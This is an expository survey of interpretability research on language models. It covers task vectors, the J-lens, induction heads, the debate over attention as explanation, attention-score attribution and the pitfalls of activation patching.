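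Todd and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result by studying attention heads. They used activation patching to find a small set of heads that pass on information about the task, averaged each head's output over many prompts, and added the averages together. They called the sum a function vector. When they inserted it while a model processed a prompt without examples, the model carried out tasks such as giving an antonym, even in the middle of ordinary prose.

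Later work found limits to what task vectors can do. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector acts much like a single example blended from those in the prompt. Because a single example cannot determine every mapping from inputs to outputs, they predicted that task vectors would fail for high-rank mappings, which need several independent examples, and confirmed this in language models.

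Even in the cases that work, the copied vector holds only part of the model's state. In Hendel's experiment, the vector at the arrow carries the instruction but contains nothing about the new query, because the donor prompt had a different one. To answer with the right capital, the layers above must use attention to fetch the new query from the cache entries at its own position.

### Words a model is ready to use

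The most extensive study of the stream's working contents is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which looked for concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many specialized processes at once and can then be used for speech and deliberate reasoning.

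Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for the way layers change their inputs. Nudge a residual vector at layer $l$ and position $j$ a little, and the final vectors change at that position and at all later ones. To a first approximation the change is linear, so a matrix of derivatives describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over a thousand prompts and all pairs of positions, and apply it before the output layer. In row-vector notation:

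$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts},\, j,\, i \ge j}\left[\frac{\partial x_i^L}{\partial x_j^l}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x J_l)\, W_U\big)$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix turns the J-lens into the logit lens. The average is meant to separate a vector's general tendency to make the model say "spider" from its effect in one prompt. In the Gemma example, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" tops the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows anything relevant.

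The J-lens yields one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Only about 25 of these are typically active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, and they account for at most 10% of the variance of the residual vectors. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors built from a few of these directions with positive weights. The readouts are noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the token the model is about to write.

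Readouts from the layers in between show intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" to complete, the J-lens at the last position showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers. Intermediate results also appeared while models were writing about something else. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the readout in the middle of the word "crookedly". Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

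To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers measured a vector's components along two of them and exchanged the two values, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" at all positions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random alternative produced the answer for that alternative in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping France for China works in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, so different computations use the same direction. But across 16 such prompt types, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

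Swapping the animal works about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the number, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether other directions would work as well. For 90 two-step questions, they built a vector for the middle step without the J-lens, by averaging residual vectors over prompts that imply that step. They split this vector into its J-space part, which held about 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the J-space components at their original values, so most of the remainder's influence had also passed through the J-space.

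### Present but unused, and used but absent

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from it, and the same limit applies to the J-lens. In one example from the study, a model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts whatever the task. After the researchers swapped the "Spanish" representation for "French", the model answered "Bonjour" when asked for the word for hello, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish, which shows that the representation influenced its answers to the questions but not its continuation.

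The reverse also happens, for example when a model continues a text with lines of fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line, and Sonnet 4.5 wraps its lines at about the right place. Yet no number appears in the readouts, and swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When asked how long the line is, the model does show numbers in the readouts, at twenty positions, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65. An empty readout is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a result or isn't using it.

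The same division appears when Gurnee and colleagues remove the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions drops to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely declines. Performance on school mathematics problems falls much less if the model writes out its steps than if it answers directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the written steps hold some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally, which fits the access rule.

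### Repeating the work on other models

Anthropic asked outside researchers for comments before publication and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public.

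Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but his results on Qwen are mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported thinking of, and the multilingual experiments worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he attributes to either a mistake of his own or a weaker model. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. He suspects that his questions were too easy, because pairs like France and Paris may be so closely related in the model's vectors that changing one changes the other. He may be right, but the comparison between middle step and answer rules out this explanation for Claude and does not for Qwen. For now, the best causal evidence for unspoken steps in the J-space comes from models whose internals only Anthropic can examine.

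The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in a test on GPT-2 small and medium. The test measured how highly each lens ranks the token that the model will eventually choose, and the logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of the 23 in the medium one. This is an odd standard for the J-lens, which people value for showing something other than the next token. However, it also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. Fitting it on more text didn't help, and too little text is unlikely to explain the result anyway, since Nanda notes that ten prompts do almost as well as a thousand in Anthropic's comparison.

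The logit lens does unusually well on GPT-2, and the two versions tested have at most 355 million parameters. The test also included no swaps and no questions with a hidden middle step. It is therefore a reason not to assume that the J-lens is the better decoder in every model, but it provides little evidence about whether larger models keep intermediate results in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably in earlier layers.

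### How the contents reach a position

Nanda gives a simple argument that the residual stream must hold intermediate results. A model that works out $(3 + 4) \times 2$ in a single pass has to represent the 7 somewhere, and everything one layer passes to the next goes through the residual stream, so the 7 must be there. The argument covers only the path up through the layers, and it doesn't establish which position holds the 7 or how it got there.

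The swap experiments also leave this open. In the two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position and over a range of layers, which also changes the keys and values. The answer would be 6 whether the model worked out the animal at the last position or fetched it from the position of "webs".

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the residual vectors of the user's message only. When later asked about implanted thoughts, the model named the word in most trials. They had added nothing at the positions where it answered, so attention must have carried the word there. They then identified the 1% of middle-layer heads whose weights are best suited to copying J-space directions from one position to another. Switching off these heads reduced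 the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

Their experiment with word lists shows that one position needs to hold little of the past. After a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appear in the J-lens readout at the current comma, counting all the middle layers together. Any single layer shows only one or two. Older words drop out of the readout as new ones arrive, but their keys and values remain in the cache, where a head at a later position can still attend to them.

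## What does an attention pattern show, and what does it leave out?

The cache holds far more than each new position can use, and the attention patterns show which entries its heads draw on. Sometimes selecting those entries is nearly the whole computation. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer toy models.

### A head that continues repetitions

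An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text consists of a start marker and the words "fox jar pin fox", a good guess for the next word is "jar", because "jar" followed "fox" the first time. Two heads in successive layers are enough to produce this guess.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the stream. In the second layer, the induction head at the last position computes a query that matches any key meaning "the previous token was fox". Suppose that a match gives a score of 6 and everything else a score of 0:

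| Position | Token | Note from the first layer | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | fox | previous: start marker | 0 | 0.25% |
| 3 | jar | previous: fox | 6 | 99% |
| 4 | pin | previous: jar | 0 | 0.25% |
| 5 | fox | previous: pin | 0 | 0.25% |

The value at position 3 contains "jar", and the head's output raises the probability of that word. If the text ends in "jar" instead of the second "fox", the match moves to position 4 and the same head copies "pin". Only the attention weights differ between the two texts, so the prediction can be worked out from the text and this one pattern.

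A head sets its attention weights with one matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and moves content with another, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Researchers call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Both are applied to the residual vector at "jar", but $W_{QK}$ uses the information stored there about the previous token, while $W_{OV}$ uses the information about "jar" itself. The attention pattern shows that the two positions matched, but not what they matched on or what the head then moved.

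The induction head also depends on the head below it. A head can use an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026, *Every Component is a Lookup*). Here the earlier output enters through the keys, so during decoding the note "previous: fox" is stored in the cached key of position 3. Even in the best case, an attention pattern results from comparing vectors the model already holds.

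### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before anyone traced induction heads, people colored the words of a text by attention weight and assumed the brightest ones were responsible for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that assumption, mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one hidden vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

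They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, average agreement was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. Agreement was similarly weak when they measured each word's effect by deleting it and letting the attention weights change. With a simpler encoder that processes every word separately, agreement with the gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

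Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights of trained models without changing anything else. In one negative review, the model put a high weight on "waste". They found a set of weights that favored "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

This is possible because attention averages the hidden vectors. If the vectors at most words are close to the same vector $h$, then $\sum_j a_j h_j \approx h$ for any weights that sum to one. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" also reflects the words around it, so it can contain the reviewer's verdict. This mixing would also explain why attention agreed better with gradients when the encoder didn't mix words.

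Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument based on altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately and hadn't shown that any model would produce them. Reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens and the model predicts a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

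Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on all words. On sorting news articles by topic, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights on such a task proves little. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while using weights as different as possible. They succeeded, although the weights didn't differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they imposed various sets of weights on a simple network that processes each word separately and has no access to context. These are its F1 scores:

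| Imposed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights also work in a different network, so they can't be arbitrary. The adversarial weights mostly don't, but on the anemia task they work as well as the originals, so Jain and Wallace's objection stands for that task. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the modest claim that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

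Later work narrowed the original result. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that adversarial attention weights are harder to find when a model also learns to fill in masked words, which presumably keeps each hidden vector closer to its own word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

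Others tried to repair the measure. Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), objected that the weight ignores the vector it multiplies. They proposed using the length of the weighted vector, which in the notation above is

$$\left\lVert a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV} \right\rVert$$

A position with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much, though it looks dimmer on a heat map of attention weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists multiplying weight by vector length among several repairs to attention as a measure of importance. It also reports Bastings and Filippova's objection that there is little reason to insist on attention when other methods measure the importance of inputs directly.

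Length also doesn't indicate direction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 that supposedly helps the model supply a missing name by copying it. When the researchers removed signals feeding into this head alone, its attention score fell as expected, but the model's score for the correct name rose, which they could not explain. If the result holds, stronger attention by this head makes the correct name less likely.

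In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still presented the 2019 positions as resting mainly on experiments, and cited an argument that the answer depends on the task. Recent circuit research has mostly dropped the yes-or-no question and studies the parts of attention separately. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores a connection between two positions by estimating how patching the value, the key or the query would change the output. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyzes a small transformer as a graph in which queries, keys and the weighted sum are separate nodes. Chen and colleagues, however, still use raw weights for part of their analysis. They begin tracing a prediction by multiplying each weight by how far its content pushes toward the predicted token. Further down in the model they use the weights alone,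 because there is no longer a single target direction to measure against.

The 2019 experiments used one attention layer directly below the output, so they can't establish what attention patterns mean in a transformer with dozens of layers. For such models, the more useful evidence comes from cases where researchers know what a head's output contains and can compare it with the pattern.

### Weight that moves no content

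Softmax weights sum to one, so a head always has to attend to something. When no earlier position matches its query, the weight often goes to the start marker. Researchers call a position that receives this weight an attention sink. The marker is the same in every text, and the causal mask lets the first position read only itself, so the marker's vectors are always the same too. A head that puts all its weight there adds the same vector to the residual stream in every text.

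In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) encountered this in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) when they set out to decode the outputs of 25 important heads in the upper half of the model. These heads often attended only to the marker, and their output then contained no information, so the researchers trained their decoder only on texts in which a head gave the marker less than 60% of its weight. They tried no other threshold and don't report how often heads exceeded it, so this shows that sinks occur in that model but not how common they are.

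Weighting an attention pattern by vector norm corrects for a sink only if the sink's value vector is short. A long vector that never changes scores highly even though it carries no information about the text. The weight on a sink can still be informative, because it rises and falls with how well the other positions match the query.

### Information from a position the head ignored

A head's output can also reveal something about a token that received almost no weight. Huang and colleagues' method makes this visible. To find out what a vector encodes, they look for other inputs that lead the model to almost the same vector. The vector encodes what these inputs share, but not what varies among them. A second network proposes candidate inputs, and the researchers run each one through the original model to check how close its vector is.

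They applied this to a two-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers, one character at a time, with 98% accuracy. At the equals sign, the model has to produce the first digit of the sum, which depends on whether the tens digits produce a carry. One first-layer head supplies the information about the carry. On one input, it attended almost solely to the tens digit of the second number, an 8. Someone looking only at the pattern would conclude that the head's output contains only "there is an 8 in the tens place".

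But all the inputs that gave nearly the same output also had a tens digit between 4 and 8 in the first number. Any of these digits produces a carry when added to 8. When the researchers wrote inputs by hand with a digit outside this range, the head no longer attended to the 8 alone, and its output was very different. A digit within the range attracts no attention, so when nearly all the weight is on the 8, the other digit must be between 4 and 8. The head passes on this information even though it moves no content from that digit.

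*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports the same effect in ordinary text and calls it an absence rule. In one example, a certain word activates an output feature unless "twitter" also appears, because "twitter" draws attention away from that word and suppresses the feature. The researchers looked for such rules only in the first attention layer, and they note that the distracting words may be rare in natural text.

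A heat map of a head's attention on one input doesn't show how the head would distribute its weight on other inputs, which depends on $W_{QK}$ and the vectors it compares.

### Positions that hold more than their own token

In the first layer, attending to a word means reading only that word. In higher layers, the word's vector may also contain information that attention has brought in from earlier positions.

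Huang and colleagues show that an attention pattern can be misleading. They trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, since "v" occurs eight times before the bar. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier ones and gathers an estimate of their number, which the MLP refines. In the second layer, the colon attends almost exclusively to the "v" after the bar.

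The colon receives the count, although its attention pattern makes it look as if it receives the letter itself. When the researchers searched for inputs that led to the same head output at the colon, the count stayed fixed, but the letter could change to almost any other. They confirmed the route with activation patching, using a donor text that differed in one letter, so that the count changed. Copying the first-layer head's output at the target letter from the donor run into the original run accounted for the whole effect on the answer, and patching the second-layer head as well added almost nothing. Donor texts that differed in more ways showed that the model also uses rough cues such as the length of the text.

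Multiplying the attention patterns of successive layers would trace the weight from the colon to the final "v" and on to the earlier ones. This would correctly identify the letters involved, but it wouldn't show whether the model passes on their number, positions or identity.

### Tracing a score to features

Explaining why a head attends where it does requires looking inside its attention scores. Anthropic's earlier method, the attribution graph, didn't do this. The graph breaks a model's vectors down into features, which are directions that stand for something recognizable, and draws an arrow wherever one feature contributes to another in a later layer. The method kept these contributions additive by freezing every attention pattern at its values for the prompt.

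Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain what a graph leaves out when its attention patterns are frozen. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph for this prompt, a strong arrow leads from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". The arrow is correct but explains almost nothing, because it leaves out the difficult part, which is why the heads attended to "Sally" and not to another word. They concede that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

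The new method takes advantage of the form of the scores. Before the softmax, a score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual vectors when the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, on both sides. Write $u_f$ for the direction of feature $f$, $\alpha_f$ and $\beta_g$ for how active the features are at positions $i$ and $j$, and $r$ for what the autoencoder leaves over, including a constant:

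$$x_i = \sum_f \alpha_f u_f + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g \beta_g u_g + r_j$$

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_f \sum_g \alpha_f \beta_g \; u_f W_{QK}\, u_g^{\top} \;+\; \text{terms containing } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

Each term in the double sum corresponds to a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it may attend to. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contribute most to the score. The researchers also compute how much each head contributes to a given arrow by multiplying its attention weight by the effect of its $W_{OV}$ on the two features involved.

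For "Aunt Sally", the important heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked the first "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching a first name with the title in front of it. These heads do the same jobs as the previous-token and induction heads above, but match on meaning as well as on the exact word. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the first "Sally", but only where it entered the scores of the selected heads. The values still contained "Sally", yet Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts.

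Several pairs of features can contribute independently to one attention score. Suppose the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Mary". The feature for "Mary" at that position matches the feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue". The feature for an aunt's name separately matches its counterpart at "Sue". The mixed pairs contribute little. A heat map would show both matches as a single bright cell.

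### How Haiku checks the color of a banana

In another example, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow" it answers "No". They expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a "correct answer" feature and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to a feature for false statements about equalities and then to one for discordant statements. The plausibility and discordance features both received strong input from the position of "banana". This input consisted of banana features and generic noun features, and it varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained why one set of inputs activated the plausibility feature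 and the other activated the discordance feature.

The difference was in which heads carried the input. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried it when the color was right, and another, the discordance heads, carried it when the color was wrong. This happens because the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while the pair "red" and "banana" does the opposite. Each group's $W_{OV}$ turns similar input into a different output, so what the group writes into the stream indicates whether the color was right.

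To test this account, the researchers changed only the input to these heads' queries on the yellow banana prompt, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer flipped to "No". Amplifying the output of just one discordance head also flipped it. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention, and the researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct but fail only one to count as false.

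The same concordance heads respond to arithmetic. When the prompt asks whether 18 + 5 = 23, they attend more from "23" to the "5" than to a "6" in its place. The features involved indicate numbers at intervals of five, and again there is no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

This example is stronger evidence for the attention account than the induction head is. An induction head's pattern selects which content to copy, but in this example the content is much the same in both cases, and the pattern determines whether the result is "plausible" or "discordant". A graph with frozen patterns would show an arrow from "banana" to either result but omit the role of the color, which enters only through the queries.

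The method explains scores, but a weight also depends on the competing scores at other positions, and so far researchers have to find the important inhibiting pairs by hand. The autoencoder's error terms, the parts of the activations it fails to reconstruct, can also hide some of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the option "1945" because a "correct answer" feature was active there. The researchers confirmed this by moving the feature to the wrong options, which changed the model's answer. They could not fully work out how the feature had arisen, because the error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

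### One job spread over several heads

A head isn't necessarily a unit with one job. In a toy model from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers created five attentional features, each with its own pattern $A_k$ and its own content matrix $M_k$. They then trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads. Head $h$ uses a mixture of the patterns and the same mixture of the content matrices, with learned coefficients $m_{h,k}$. Multiplying this out gives

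$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_k m_{h,k} A_k\Big) X \Big(\sum_l m_{h,l} M_l\Big) = \sum_{k,l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A_k X M_l$$

where $X$ holds the residual vectors and $m_k$ is the pair of coefficients for feature $k$. The terms with $k = l$ are the ones the model should produce. In the others, content meant for one feature travels along the pattern of another. They would vanish if all five pairs $m_k$ were perpendicular, but a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The model can tolerate the interference if the patterns and content matrices are mostly zeros, so that few features are active together. In the experiment, the five features did share the two heads, though they mostly stopped doing so when the content matrices were dense. The map of either head would then show a blend of several features, and no single map would show any one of them completely.

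Anthropic presented this as informal notes rather than finished research. The model was given the five patterns and could mix them freely, whereas a real head has to compute its weights from queries and keys through a softmax. The experiment shows that such sharing is possible in principle, but not that language models do it.

Kamath and colleagues' interventions on Haiku show that several heads can perform the same function. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to stop the repetition. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that heads in later layers start attending when an earlier one stops. A head may therefore have been contributing to the behavior even if switching it off changes nothing. They also warn that their labels describe what a head does on one prompt, not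 its role in general.

### What a pattern carries by itself

In the first layer, the text and a head's attention pattern together determine the head's output exactly, because the content at each position depends only on the token and its position number. In higher layers, the same weight on the same word can move information about a letter or a count, so the text and the pattern no longer determine the output. Even when the pattern provides the answer, as in the banana example, it depends on vectors for the things being compared. Later layers don't take the pattern as input, so the result of the banana comparison can affect them only because the heads write "plausible" or "discordant" into the residual stream.

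## How do patching experiments separate where a model looks from what it finds there?

When a head's output differs between two texts, the head may have attended to different positions, or the vectors at the positions it attended to may differ. Recordings of the model's activity usually show both differences. To find out which one matters for the model's answer, researchers change one and hold the other fixed.

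Patching experiments mainly use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model reads the first prompt, then the second, and then the second again with one internal vector copied from the first run. If it now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied vector carries something that the answer depends on. The first run is called the donor and the second the target. Other names for the method include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

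Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect patching experiments to a definition from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Keeping the other variables fixed takes some effort in a transformer, because a change to one vector spreads to the layers above it and to later positions. Patching methods differ mainly in how much of this spread they allow.

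### One output, two causes

Take a head that reads two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and finds the values 2 and −1 there. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) Its output is

$$0.9 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot (-1) = 1.7$$

In one donor text, the two weights have changed places, so the output is $0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.9 \cdot (-1) = -0.7$. In another donor text, the weights are the original ones but the values have changed places, and the output is $0.9 \cdot (-1) + 0.1 \cdot 2 = -0.7$ again. If a researcher copies the head's output from either donor into the target, the rest of the model receives the same number and responds in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to copy the weights and the values separately. The table gives the head's output in the target after each patch:

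| What the researcher copies | Donor with swapped weights | Donor with swapped values | Donor with both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head's output | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| The weights, with the target's values | −0.7 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| The values, with the target's weights | 1.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The last column contains a trap. When the donor differs in both respects, the two changes cancel and the output patch has no effect at all, although each separate patch has a large one. Write $a$ and $v$ for the target's weights and values and $a'$ and $v'$ for the donor's. The difference in output has three parts:

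$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, v_j + \sum_j a_j\, (v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

For the last donor these are −2.4, −2.4 and 4.8. The third part belongs to neither cause alone, so one can't generally divide an effect into a percentage from the pattern and a percentage from the values.

The attention pattern depends on both the query and the keys. If the query is 1 and the keys are 2.2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the keys reverses the weights, and so does changing the query to −1. Whether the query or the keys changed matters for locating the working state, because the keys are already in the cache when the new position starts, while the new position computes the query itself.

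Many studies still patch only the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses a donor text in which the differences between successive numbers repeat, and a target text made up only of 100s. It copies one head's output at the final position from donor to target. This can identify a head that helps continue the number pattern, but it can't show whether the head attended to different positions in the donor text or found different numbers at the same positions.

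### Restoring a fact

The best-known patching experiment copies whole residual vectors. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. The donor was an ordinary run on "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the model predicts "Seattle". In the target run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting the correct answer. They then restored one residual vector at a time to its value from the donor run and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

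Restoring one position at a time was important because replacing the vectors at every position of a layer, as KV-Direct's developers did, reproduces the donor's answer regardless of which position holds the relevant result.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. When Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLPs had added at the last subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

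They also restored a vector at that token while holding the MLPs above it at their noisy outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention at its noisy outputs instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

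This result supports the residual-stream account and ties it to a specific position and range of layers. It supports the cache account equally well, because the restored vector is at an earlier position than the answer and can affect the answer only through the keys and values that the model computes from it. Because the patch changes both keys and values, it doesn't show whether later heads attend more to the subject or attend to it as before but get more information from it.

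Later work made the location less certain. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. The clear peak near layer 16 was no longer prominent. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as with replacement, depending on the details. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms by producing internal vectors unlike any that occur with ordinary text. But they don't dismiss the noise results as illusions, and replacement gave the sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks.

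As a second argument for their location, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris, and the edit also worked for paraphrases. But Hase and others (2023) found that such edits work in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run, while the weights that supply it may be elsewhere.

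### A patch that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation for Hase's finding, and it is also a warning about fine-grained patches. Instead of a whole vector, a researcher can copy only its component along one direction $u$ of length one. If $x_D$ is the donor's vector and $x_T$ the target's, the patched vector is

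$$x_T + \big((x_D - x_T) \cdot u\big)\, u$$

Suppose that the vector has two numbers and that later layers respond only to the second. The donor's vector is (1, 0) and the target's is (−1, 0). The second number is 0 in both runs, so copying the whole vector doesn't affect later layers. But copying only the component along the diagonal, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, adds (1, 1) to the target's vector, which becomes (0, 1). Later layers now respond to a 1 that neither text produces by itself.

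The first number differs between the two texts but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is the same for both texts. A diagonal patch uses the difference in the first number to change the second, so the diagonal direction appears to carry the relevant information.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they were studying in GPT-2 small, and they found others in factual recall. They also show that editing a fact with a minimal change to one MLP's weights is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction. The edit can therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway, even if the fact was never stored in that MLP.

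The illusion arises most easily when a researcher searches for whichever direction changes the answer, or patches inside an MLP, where many directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream, using directions from a lens fitted on other text, so the illusion is less of a concern there. As a simple precaution, researchers can also copy the whole vector. If only the partial patch has an effect, either the direction is illusory or the rest of the vector normally cancels its effect.

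### Blocking the route

Causal tracing shows where restoring a vector is enough to bring back an answer. Attention knockout can test which positions pass information to which others, which causal tracing doesn't show. A researcher picks a later and an earlier position and sets the attention scores from the later position to the earlier one to minus infinity in every head of chosen layers, the same way the causal mask blocks later tokens.

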